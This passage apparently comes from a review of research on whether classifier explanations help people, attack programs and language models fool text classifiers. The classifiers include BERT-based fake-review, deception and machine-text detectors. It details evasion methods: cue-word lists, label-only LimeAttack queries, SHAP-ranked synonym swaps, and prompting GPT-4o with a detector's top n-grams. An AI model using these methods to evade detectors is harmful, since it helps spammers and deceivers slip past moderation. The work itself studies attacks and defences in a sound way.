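If a method scores well in planted-word tests on the same kind of model, an attacker can expect a decisive word near the top of its list and so needs fewer queries to find one. On BERT's toxicity texts, the planted token ranked first on average when words were ranked by the size of the gradient, but about 45th when they were ranked by its average. A method doesn't have to rank the right word first to be useful, because someone who can query the classifier could check the first few words with only a few queries.

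A real review may contain no single word that decides the label. In the invented hotel review from earlier, for example, a correct explanation would rank "Chicago" first, but deleting only that word doesn't change the label. The attacker may also be unable to replace the top word without changing what the review says. Removing a planted token doesn't affect the meaning, but replacing "dullest" in a film review may change the opinion it expresses. The tests measure whether a method finds influential words, not whether anyone could replace them unnoticed.

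Gradient size, the best method for BERT in the planted-word tests, also doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the score. Evidence from inside a model suggests that direction is harder to recover than importance. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) split the internal numbers of GPT-2 into thousands of simpler features and compared each feature's overall SHAP score with what happened when they altered the feature. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. Different explanation methods correlated more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80), so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is right.

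Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, the explanation methods identified the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. Explanations of a text apparently reveal little about what is missing from it, which makes them less useful to an attacker looking for words to add.

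GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these results and those on actors' names do not show how well explanations work on current language models. For BERT, a good score on these tests does not guarantee that an explanation will help people. LIME found the single planted token in at least 98% of texts, but its highlights did not help participants in Arora and colleagues' experiment fool a BERT classifier of hotel reviews.

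## People editing reviews with and without explanations

Arora and colleagues tested whether explanations help people fool a classifier by having 173 crowdworkers edit hotel reviews with several kinds of explanation or none. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues did not compare people with and without explanations, so they could not tell whether explanations helped.

### The editing exercise

Each participant worked through 30 reviews from Ott and colleagues' collection in about 90 minutes. For each review, the participant first guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake. The participant then saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence. If the label changed, the participant moved on.

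The classifier's confidence updated on the screen three seconds after the latest edit, so participants could test an idea almost immediately. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, which means each participant saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts. Because the groups without explanations also had this feedback, the experiment measures what an explanation adds to it. An explanation may be more or less useful to someone who can't query the classifier.

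Each participant edited 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Explanations appeared only during training, and the highlights changed as the participant edited. On the test reviews, participants had to rely on what they had learned. Everyone trained on the same 20 reviews, but Arora and colleagues gave each of five cohorts different test reviews so that the results would not depend on a few texts.

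Participants had to preserve the experience of the stay and the reviewer's stance. To enforce this, the researchers discarded a submission if the participant had deleted half of the original words or if word changes exceeded 90% of the review's length. They then read the remaining edits and rejected any that broke the rules. These limits allow heavy editing, so a changed label in this experiment may reflect many changed words.

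Participants earned $20, plus bonuses of 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each changed label. An earlier test with two reviews had excluded people who guessed within five seconds, skipped the editing or wrote ungrammatical text.

### Seven groups and a linear student

One classifier was a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of single words, with an accuracy of 87.8%, and the other was BERT, with 89.8%. Two groups attacked the logistic regression, one without explanations and one with highlights based on the model's coefficients.

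Five groups attacked BERT. One had no explanation. Three saw highlights, from LIME in one group, integrated gradients in another, and the coefficients of a linear student in the third. The fifth group saw the linear student's highlights and a list of its cue words. Each group had 25 members, except one that lost two people for breaking the rules.

To train the student, Arora and colleagues downloaded about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and used BERT's labels for them as the correct answers. This doesn't require knowing which reviews are really fake, so anyone who can submit enough reviews to a classifier could do the same. The 20 words with the largest weights for each class in the student model became the cue words.

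The student gave the same label as BERT to 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but a student that labelled every review genuine might have agreed with BERT about as often. The researchers collected the reviews in much the same way as Ott and colleagues had collected genuine ones, so most were presumably genuine. If BERT was as accurate on them as on the test reviews, it labelled about nine in ten of them genuine. Arora and colleagues don't report how BERT's labels divided. The editing results are better evidence that the student picked up words that matter to BERT.

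### Results on the test reviews

The first two columns of figures in this table come from the test reviews, which participants edited without seeing any explanation. The last column gives the share of labels they changed during training.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Fall in confidence, test | Labels changed, test | Labels changed, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 5.9 points | 15.0% | 8.2% |
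| Logistic regression | Own coefficients | 8.9 points | 16.0% | 36.7% |
| BERT | None | 9.2 points | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| BERT | LIME | 6.1 points | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 10.4 points | 13.6% | 23.6% |
| BERT | Student's coefficients | 14.9 points | 21.3% | 32.2% |
| BERT | Student's coefficients and cue words | 23.6 points | 31.6% | 40.6% |

People who had seen the cue words changed BERT's label on almost a third of the test reviews, compared with an eighth for people who had seen no explanation.

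The drops in confidence are useful for comparing groups that attacked the same classifier, but not for comparing the two classifiers. Without explanations, participants changed the logistic regression's label slightly more often than BERT's, yet the logistic regression's confidence fell less on average. This is probably because BERT's confidence started closer to 100%, so it had further to fall whenever the label changed.

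### How certain the gains are

To estimate the effect of each explanation, Arora and colleagues fitted the model

y = β₀ + β(explanation) + α(cohort),

where y is the outcome, β(explanation) is the difference from the group that attacked the same classifier without an explanation, and α(cohort) allows for some sets of test reviews being harder than others. The table gives the estimated differences on the test reviews, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

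| Explanation | Extra fall in confidence | Extra labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: own coefficients | 2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |
| BERT: LIME | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) | 1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| BERT: student's coefficients | 5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) | 7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) |
| BERT: student's coefficients and cue words | 14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) | 18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) |

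The intervals exclude zero only for the cue-word group. That group's extra fall in confidence is about five times its standard error, so it would remain significant after a correction for testing several explanations.

The result for logistic regression is weaker than the paper's text suggests. Arora and colleagues report in the text that the gain in confidence reduction is 3.0 points and significant at the 0.05 level. Their table gives 2.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, and marks the result as significant only at the 0.1 level. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.07. The abstract nevertheless presents this gain as one of the main findings. The changed labels add little support, since the difference between 15.0% and 16.0% is two or three reviews out of 250 attempts (25 people editing ten reviews each).

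Both gains from the student's coefficients without the cue words are also significant only at the 0.1 level, although the paper's conclusion describes these coefficients as effective.

The formula also has no term for the individual participant. Some people are better editors than others, so ten results from one person carry less information than ten results from ten people. If the intervals don't allow for this, they are too narrow. That would further weaken the borderline results, though the cue-word result is much further from the significance threshold.

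### Editing with the explanation in view

When the model was logistic regression, participants who could see the exact coefficients during training changed 36.7% of the labels, compared with 8.2% for those who couldn't. This advantage almost disappeared on the test reviews, which were shown without highlights.

Integrated gradients show a similar pattern on BERT, raising the share of changed labels by an estimated 8.8 points in the training phase (interval 0.6 to 16.9) but having no clear effect on the test reviews. LIME's highlights did not help in either phase.

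Arora and colleagues withheld explanations from the test reviews to find out what participants had understood. The training results are closer to a real attack, because an attacker can keep a published list of coefficients open while editing and doesn't have to memorise it. These results suggest that coefficients reveal exploitable features even when people remember little of them afterwards. However, the participants got new highlights after every edit, which a website that explains each verdict would provide only to people who resubmitted their reviews.

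LIME failed even though participants followed its highlights. With LIME, 67.2% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, more than with any other explanation. About 20% would have fallen there if participants had ignored the highlights. But edits to words that LIME highlighted contributed less to the fall in confidence than edits to words that integrated gradients or the student highlighted. This may be because LIME's scores describe heavily cut versions of a review, while participants were editing nearly complete ones.

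### Why the cue words helped

A list of words may be easier to remember than highlights, because the cue words were the same for all 20 training reviews, while the highlights differed from one review to the next. Participants kept using the list after it disappeared from the screen. Cue words appeared in 17.1% of insertions during training and 18.2% during testing, and the share of deletions that removed a cue word fell only from 21.2% to 17.3%.

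In the interviews by Lai and colleagues, all eight people who had read guidelines for spotting fake reviews remembered a couple of the rules and applied them. Seven of the 12 who had seen worked examples relied on memorised words or patterns. Arora and colleagues' participants worked online, so some may also have written the cue words down. If so, the test would be a poor measure of understanding, though the list of words would be just as useful to an attacker.

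The list also gave participants words to add, which highlights cannot do. The experiment can't separate the effect of this advantage from the effect of the list being easy to remember, because no group saw the list without the highlights and none saw a list of words for only one class.

Consistency may explain why the linear student's highlights appeared to help more than LIME's, even though LIME queries BERT about the specific review. The student gives "husband" the same weight in every review, while LIME can give it a high score in one review and a low score in another. LIME's varying scores may describe BERT correctly, but they are harder to turn into a rule.

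Arora and colleagues gave no cue words to the groups attacking the logistic regression, so their experiment can't show which classifier is easier to exploit with equal help. The nearest comparison is between the two groups that saw only highlights based on coefficients, but their estimated gains on the test reviews are too uncertain to tell which is larger. Cue words should work at least as well against logistic regression, because they would come from its actual weights rather than from a model imitating the classifier.

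The experiment also used only one collection of reviews, one fine-tuned BERT and one student. A classifier trained on texts from a single source might rely on fewer words like "Chicago" that an editor could change without altering the review's meaning.

### How a linear student can imitate BERT

The proof by Leemann and colleagues concerns scores, but the student only had to match the signs of BERT's scores. Suppose BERT gives three reviews scores of 4.0, 3.8 and −3.5, and the student gives them 1.5, 6.0 and −2.0. The student misses every score by at least 1.5 points but matches all three of BERT's labels. Its label differs from BERT's only when its error is toward zero and larger than the distance of BERT's score from zero.

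Linear models and transformers also tend to associate the same words with each class. Leemann and colleagues compared a naive Bayes model's word weights on film reviews with the word scores that SLALOM, their two-number model, gave for three transformers. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship, the correlation was 0.63 for BERT, 0.69 for DistilBERT and 0.62 for GPT-2. The rankings are clearly related, but a linear model would still get many individual words wrong. These figures are for sentiment, and the correlation could be weaker for fake reviews.

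An editor does not even need the right label to lower BERT's confidence in "fake". It is enough to know that deleting a certain word usually lowers the score. If the deletion fails in a particular review, the editor can see this in the live feedback and try another word.

The 88.2% agreement applies only to unedited reviews. The student is probably less reliable on edited ones, because successful edits bring BERT's score close to zero, where even a small error can make the student predict the wrong label.

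### Fooling a classifier without being able to predict it

None of the explanations helped participants guess the classifier's label. Those attacking logistic regression guessed correctly 53.1% of the time without an explanation and 54.5% with one. For BERT, accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 60.5%, and no group differed significantly from the participants who saw no explanation, who were right 57.1% of the time. The cue-word group was the best at changing BERT's label but the least accurate at guessing it.

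Guessing a model's label is harder than editing a review to change its score, because guessing requires weighing all the evidence in the review. Someone who knows that "husband" counts towards "fake" can lower a linear model's "fake" score by deleting the word, whatever the other words are. To guess the label, they would also need to know roughly what the other words add up to. A hotel review may contain a hundred different words, and in an experiment on property prices that Arora and colleagues cite, people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight.

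Researchers often measure how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output on new inputs, and call the model simulatable if they can. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the best-known test of this kind on text. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The text classifier was a BiLSTM that sorted excerpts from film reviews by sentiment with about 81% accuracy. A second classifier predicted people's incomes from tables of personal data.

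In one of Hase and Bansal's two tests, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, participants saw a review, the model's prediction and an altered version of the review, and predicted whether the model's output would change. Hase and Bansal selected the items so that the model was right on half of them, which prevented participants from succeeding by judging the sentiment for themselves.

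The study tested LIME and four other explanation methods. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence almost guarantees the prediction. The prototype method shows a similar training example, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the label. The fifth method combined the others. On text, participants correctly predicted the model's output 62.7% of the time without explanations. With explanations, the average change ranged from -1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, depending on the method, and no change was significant. On the income data, however, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points.

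The margins of error on text were 9 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Arora and colleagues mixed their training and test reviews to reduce this problem, but their participants' guesses did not improve either.

An explanation can reveal little about the effect of an edit. In one item, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. LIME had highlighted all three original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, so its explanation did not suggest that replacing them would change the label. Only seven of 13 participants predicted the change.

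Each decision-boundary explanation contains an edit that changes the model's label, although the edited text may be nonsense or have a different meaning. This method still had the worst average result on text, so a test based on guesses can miss information that an attacker would want.

Participants rated LIME's explanations highest for text, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that those who rated an explanation higher made better predictions with it.

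### Guessing experiments since 2024

Most newer experiments still measure how well people guess a model's output. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports that no explanation method substantially improved people's ability to predict a detector's output. SHAP and Anchor had small positive effects that were not significant.

*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) reports a better result, with explanations from LIME, integrated gradients and a third method improving participants' guesses by at least 12.9%. But participants saw an explanation of the same text whose label they were guessing, so the explanation could reveal the answer, for example if most of the highlighted words counted towards "hate speech". Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining different texts from the ones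 they used for testing.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict its other answers. Twenty-eight people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 answers in 700 that could easily be chance. The participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Persuasive details in the explanations sometimes led people to abandon correct predictions.

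### Later work on fake reviews and invented stories

Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) who read fake-review explanations still often called highlighted words confusing or arbitrary, and found explanations in ordinary language clearer. Hase and Bansal's ratings are a reason for caution, because an explanation that people like may not help them predict or fool the classifier.

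He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested whether people could learn to question the highlights. Their 234 participants judged hotel reviews from the same collection using BERT's label and ten words highlighted by LIME. Most also did an exercise in which they corrected the highlights on eight reviews and received feedback. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63% after the exercise, but this change did not differ significantly from the change among people who did not do it.

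Participants learned more about fake reviews than about BERT from the exercise. For example, they read in the feedback that "hotel" should have been neutral in one review, although LIME had marked it as a sign of deception. He et al. had chosen these corrections by hand, using published guidelines. An attacker would instead want to know which words affect BERT even though they shouldn't.

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, tried to make cue words easier to understand. They took 30 words that consistently separated fake from genuine reviews in a logistic regression and asked language models what patterns might explain them. For "husband", "vacation", "staying" and "experience", the language models suggested that fake reviewers use family roles and staged narratives to make a story plausible. A classifier that used the patterns worked better on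 hotels in other cities than one that used only words.

Qu and colleagues report that the patterns improved people's understanding of the cues. A pattern could also help someone writing fake reviews more than a word list, because it suggests further changes, such as removing "my wife" as well as "my husband". The researchers wanted to help readers detect fakes and did not ask anyone to edit reviews.

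The closest recent counterpart to Arora and colleagues' editing exercise involved no explanations. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people rewrite short accounts of personal experiences, some true and some invented. The classifier, a newer relative of BERT called ModernBERT, was 78% accurate. Participants had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one. They had to keep the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length.

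People's edits led the classifier to label 52.7% of the invented accounts as true and 52.2% of the true ones as invented. The researchers had chosen only accounts that the classifier originally labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. They also excluded 70 of the 293 human rewrites, those that raters thought were the worst match for a summary of the original story.

People without explanations therefore succeeded far more often than the 12.4% in Arora and colleagues' experiment. But they could rewrite the whole text rather than replace only a few words, and the classifier was less accurate, so the difference in success rates doesn't show that ModernBERT is easier to fool than BERT.

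Rewriting can also change a label when the rewriter knows nothing about the classifier. When Pfründer and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3.3 to paraphrase the invented accounts, the classifier labeled 35.4% of them as true after one attempt. The figure was 53.8% when they asked the model to make the accounts look true. No group of people paraphrased the accounts without trying to fool the classifier, so it is unclear how much of the human success came from rewriting alone.

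The participants seemed to know which kinds of changes would fool the classifier. When they disguised true accounts as invented, they used more words about thinking and less of the sensory and contextual detail that the theory of reality monitoring associates with real memories. They did the reverse when they disguised invented accounts as true. Pfründer and colleagues argue that people have a working knowledge of deception that they cannot put into words, but acknowledge that the changes may instead have matched features specific to this classifier. If people have such knowledge, an explanation that only confirms it would not help them much. Cue words like "Chicago" could help more, because few people would guess that naming the city makes a review look fake.

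## Programs and language models given an explanation of the classifier

A program can follow a ranking of words exactly, and a language model can work a list of words into fluent prose, whereas people forget explanations, misread them or run out of time. In one experiment, a deception classifier's accuracy fell to chance after researchers gave a language model a list of the classifier's ten most important words and phrases. The prompt also contained other information, so the list may not account for the whole drop.

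### Rewriting invented life stories

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) reports this experiment on stories from Hippocorpus, a public collection. Its creators asked people to write about a notable event from the past six months and summarise it in two or three sentences. Other people received only the summaries and wrote invented stories about the same events.

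Kleinberg and colleagues tested two classifiers on 243 true and 262 invented stories kept out of the training data. One was a support vector machine that used n-grams, meaning sequences of one to three words. After the researchers removed function words, word endings and rare n-grams, 321 features remained. The other was FLAN-T5, a transformer language model that they fine-tuned for the task.

In Study 1, GPT-4-turbo rewrote each invented story at about the same length. One prompt was for a version that would seem true to people. The other also included a statement that liars tend to avoid details anyone could check, and a request for more details that nobody could check. Neither prompt mentioned a classifier.

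Study 2 used the newer GPT-4o, with the n-gram model as the only classifier. For rewrites aimed at human readers, the researchers explained in the prompt that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For rewrites aimed at the classifier, they told GPT-4o that the target was a bag-of-words model, what probability it gave the original story of being true, and which ten n-grams were most important to it. These were "ago", "year", "event", "recent", "month ago", "memor", "day", "also", "week ago" and "last", with word endings removed. GPT-4o wrote one version of each story and got no feedback on it.

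| Rewriting of the invented stories | N-gram model: accuracy | N-gram model: invented stories caught | FLAN-T5: accuracy | FLAN-T5: invented stories caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Study 1, general request | 64% | 81% | 71% | 65% |
| Study 1, uncheckable details | 65% | 82% | 77% | 77% |
| Study 2, aimed at readers | 63% | 77% | not tested | not tested |
| Study 2, aimed at the n-gram model | 51% | 55% | not tested | not tested |

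The true stories were not rewritten, so the share of invented stories detected shows the effect of the rewriting more directly than accuracy does. In Study 2, the n-gram model detected about 58 fewer invented stories when GPT-4o had information about the model than when GPT-4o wrote for human readers, a difference too large to be due to chance. The model still detected more than half of the invented stories, but it also labelled 54% of the true stories as invented, so its accuracy fell to chance level. The classifier was weak from the start, so a fall of 13 points was enough to bring it there.

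The rewrites that worked on the classifier did not work on people. In Study 1, readers rated the true original stories 0.30 standard deviations more detailed than the invented ones, but readers who judged truthfulness directly could not tell them apart. Study 2 had 302 people rate the rewrites for detail. The gap disappeared (−0.04) when GPT-4o had written for human readers, but was 0.36 when it had written for the classifier. A human moderator who judges stories by their detail might therefore still notice something that the classifier missed.

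The stories rewritten for the classifier averaged 0.95 on an automatic measure where 1 means identical meaning, and those rewritten for readers averaged 0.91. These scores are weak evidence that the stories stayed the same, since Chiang and Lee found that changing a few words hardly affects such scores. The rewrites for the classifier averaged 215 words, compared with 275 for the originals, so GPT-4o evidently left things out.

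### Did the word list make the difference?

The gap between 51% and 63% may not be due to the explanation alone, because the two prompts in Study 2 also differed in their goal. No prompt asked GPT-4o to fool a text classifier without describing it. The researchers also never supplied the three facts separately. The probability is the least likely to have helped, because GPT-4o could not check how an edit changed it. Being told that the classifier counts words might be enough to make a capable language model change more of the vocabulary. A prompt with ten random n-grams in place of the real ones would have tested this.

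The list also didn't show whether an n-gram such as "ago" counted towards a true story or an invented one. GPT-4o had to infer this, and a wrong inference would have made the story easier to catch. It may have inferred well, perhaps because dates and intervals sound like real memories. It may also have dropped some n-grams by accident as it shortened the stories. Counting the ten n-grams before and after the rewriting would help to test these explanations.

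Shortening alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the rewrites from the general request in Study 1 were even shorter, at 206 words, and the n-gram model caught 81% of them. GPT-4o also chose more common words when it wrote for the classifier than when it wrote for people, whereas programs that swap synonyms usually insert rarer ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues never targeted a rewrite at FLAN-T5, so it is unknown whether such a list would help against a transformer. They chose the n-gram model partly because they could trace which features it used. FLAN-T5 was the more fragile of the two in Study 1, where the share of invented stories it caught fell from 80% to 65% after the general request, which included no explanation of the classifier. Free rewriting also cannot show how few word changes are needed when the rewriter has such a list.

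A word list for one deception classifier may be useless against another, like the hotel cue words on Yelp. *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (Loconte, 2026) reports that fine-tuned language models reached up to 79% accuracy on familiar datasets but fell to chance on a new one.

Mohammadi, Giachanou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Based Token Replacement on LLM-Generated Text*, did include a control with random words, but they tested classifiers that detect machine-written text. They chose words with LIME, with SHAP or at random, and replaced them with similar words that are common in human writing. The table gives the share of 120 machine-written texts that were classified as human after the replacements. The bag-of-words model here combines many decision trees, so it is not linear.

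| Words chosen by | Decision trees on TF-IDF values | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 65.0% | 25.8% | 26.7% |
| SHAP | 14.2% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

Choosing words with LIME changed the texts about as much as choosing them at random, so the two methods can be compared fairly. SHAP led to fewer changes, which may be why it did worse than random choice against the transformers. LIME's advantage over random choice is very large against the decision trees but only 11 texts against BERT, which could be chance. When GPT-4o-mini picked the substitutes, BERT's accuracy was 74% if LIME chose the words to replace and 75% if they were chosen at random.

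Mohammadi and colleagues ranked words by the absolute size of their scores, so their rankings didn't show which class each word favored either. The direction came from the substitutes, which were typical of the class they wanted to imitate. This suggests that an unsigned list can be useful to someone who knows how text in the other class sounds.

### An explanation built from labels alone

An attacker who can submit texts to a classifier does not need a published explanation of it. Like TextFooler, most attacks that query a classifier from outside use its output probabilities to rank words by importance, as *Explain2Attack* (2020) notes. This ranking fails if the classifier returns only labels, because nearly every word then gets an importance of zero.

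*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) solved this by masking several words at once. The program makes as many random variants as the text has words, submits them all, and fits LIME's linear model to the labels instead of to probabilities. The resulting word ranking is rough, because an 18-word sentence gives only 18 labels for estimating 18 coefficients and a constant. If every variant gets the same label, the fit gives no ranking.

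The program then replaces words in order of importance, using their neighbours in the word vectors that TextFooler also uses. It has no way to measure which partly edited version is closest to changing the label, so it keeps ten, some very similar to the original, some much less similar and some chosen at random.

With 100 queries per text and at most 10% of the words changed, the program made BERT misclassify 29.2% of single sentences about films. Four older attacks that also used only BERT's output labels succeeded on 26.5% to 27.0%. Human judges named the correct sentiment for 76.7% of a sample of edited sentences and 81.2% of the originals, so most of the edits seem to have preserved the sentiment.

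Zhu and colleagues also ran the program with the words in random order, allowing up to 1,000 queries. On the same film sentences, the success rate against BERT was 39.3% with LIME's ranking and 30.1% without it, and on a second collection of film sentences it was 36.5% and 32.1%. The ranking had less effect on the average number of queries, which fell from 157 to 153 in one collection and from 148 to 133 in the other.

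Using a better explanation method helped little. With 100 queries, replacing LIME with SHAP or a decision tree changed the success rate by no more than 0.2 points. With 2,000 queries, either replacement raised it by about two points. The limit on queries seems to matter more than the method, since none of the methods works well with few labels.

### Higher success or fewer queries

LIME's advantage disappears when the classifier also returns its confidence. Zhu and colleagues replaced word deletion with LIME in an attack that uses this confidence. The success rate was almost the same, but against BERT the program had to change 17.4% of the words instead of 16.3%.

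Fazla and colleagues found much the same with BeamAttack, their program for fooling misinformation classifiers. They added LIME as an alternative to the usual method of ranking words, which masks one word at a time, and compared the two in seven small tests. LIME needed 1.7 to 7.5 times as many queries, even though they had cut its variants from 5,000 to 500 per text. It never raised the success rate, and on rumours it lowered the rate against BERT from 90% to 70%. It improved the overall score, which also counts similarity to the original text, in three tests. The largest gain was from 0.78 to 0.80, on fact-checking texts against BERT.

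LIME had little room to help in these tests, because the ordinary ranking already succeeded on every text in six of them. The exception was rumours, where LIME did worse. There is no sign that an elaborate explanation reveals weaknesses that simple masking misses.

In all of these tests, the attacker has to use queries to get the explanation. A website that highlights important words beside its verdict gives the attacker a ranking after one submission. If the site also limits submissions, saving queries also raises the attack's success rate. BERT-ATTACK, which never succeeded on long news articles within 50 queries, would presumably have done better with a published ranking.

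### Aiming for a particular wrong label

When a task has more than two labels, an attacker may want one wrong answer in particular. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, computed SHAP scores for each word and each class on a small set of texts and averaged them. To move a text from class A to class B, their program ranks words by

ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w),

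where S_A(w) and S_B(w) are the average scores of word w for the two classes. It then replaces the words at the top of the ranking with synonyms, or deletes letters from them.

One news item began by reporting that court-appointed referees had recommended that "the state" pay more for New York's schools. GPT-4o-mini had classified the item as world news. The word "state" scored 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business. This difference of 0.04 put it at the top of the list. Replacing "state" with "commonwealth" changed the label to business.

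Such successes were rare. On English news, synonym edits produced the chosen wrong label in 2.3% of attempts against BERT, compared with 0.7% when the program used its ordinary ranking. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 3.0% and 2.5%, and for OpenChat, another language model, the two rankings did equally well. On Polish encyclopaedia articles, synonym edits never produced the chosen label from GPT-4o-mini. These low rates are partly due to a strict rule that each edited text had to stay at least 95% similar to the original.

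Gniewkowski and colleagues say that a brute-force search can produce up to 500 times as many candidates to test and that their method has similar success with far fewer queries. But their tables compare the two rankings with each other and give no success rate for brute force or random words.

The subtraction doesn't improve an attack on an ordinary sentiment or deception classifier. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so a word that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. Then S_B(w) = −S_A(w), and the difference is 2S_A(w), which ranks the words in the same order as S_A(w) alone.

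### Keeping explanations secret

An operator who wants to stop people gaming a classifier could withhold its explanations. Study 2 gives this policy some support, since rewriting without information about the n-gram model had almost no effect, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that attacks become less effective without knowledge of the target. Cue words helped people fool BERT, which also supports withholding explanations.

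The usual reply is that anyone who can query a classifier can recover much of what an explanation would reveal. Gniewkowski and colleagues computed their SHAP scores for GPT-4o-mini through its public interface, without access to the weights. If the classifier's confidence is hidden too, this takes more queries but is still possible. With no limit on queries, LimeAttack fooled BERT on 47.6% of film sentences using only its labels, and TextFooler fooled it on 46.5% using its confidence. LimeAttack needed an average of 821 queries and TextFooler 51.

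Some attackers may not need to query the classifier. Hippocorpus is public, so someone could train a similar n-gram model and list its important words, though two models trained on the same texts can weight the same words differently. A general language model may also be enough. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) describes a linear classifier that displays each word's exact contribution to the score, with scores above zero indicating machine-written text. In a trial on one text, an online tool for making writing seem more human left the score above 11. Gemini's rewrites for the same purpose scored about −0.3, although they were much shorter.

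This reply is weaker when people can make few queries to the classifier. Police forces and businesses in several countries already assess statements by their language, and someone who gives a single statement cannot experiment on a classifier. A published word list could be the only information they have about it. On a review site, a determined spammer can experiment from many accounts, though each one takes some effort or money to set up.

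The kind of explanation also matters. An operator could show authors highlights in their own reviews and keep the list of cue words private, though a patient attacker could compile a list from enough highlighted reviews.

Keeping explanations secret also leaves people whose honest texts get the wrong label with less evidence when they object, and outsiders cannot discover that a classifier relies on words such as "Chicago" or "ago". Moderators can still benefit from private explanations, as Lai and Tan's participants did when they saw highlights alongside the classifier's label.

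Making the classifier harder to fool would reduce the need for secrecy, but the evidence for two ways of doing this is limited. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend combining several transformers. The combination let through 27.5% of the texts edited with LIME, far fewer than the decision trees but slightly more than BERT alone. Gniewkowski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on edited Polish articles, which cut the success rate of synonym edits from 1.7% to 0.3%, or from about six articles to one. Deleting letters still worked on 7.5% of the articles, down from 10.9%.
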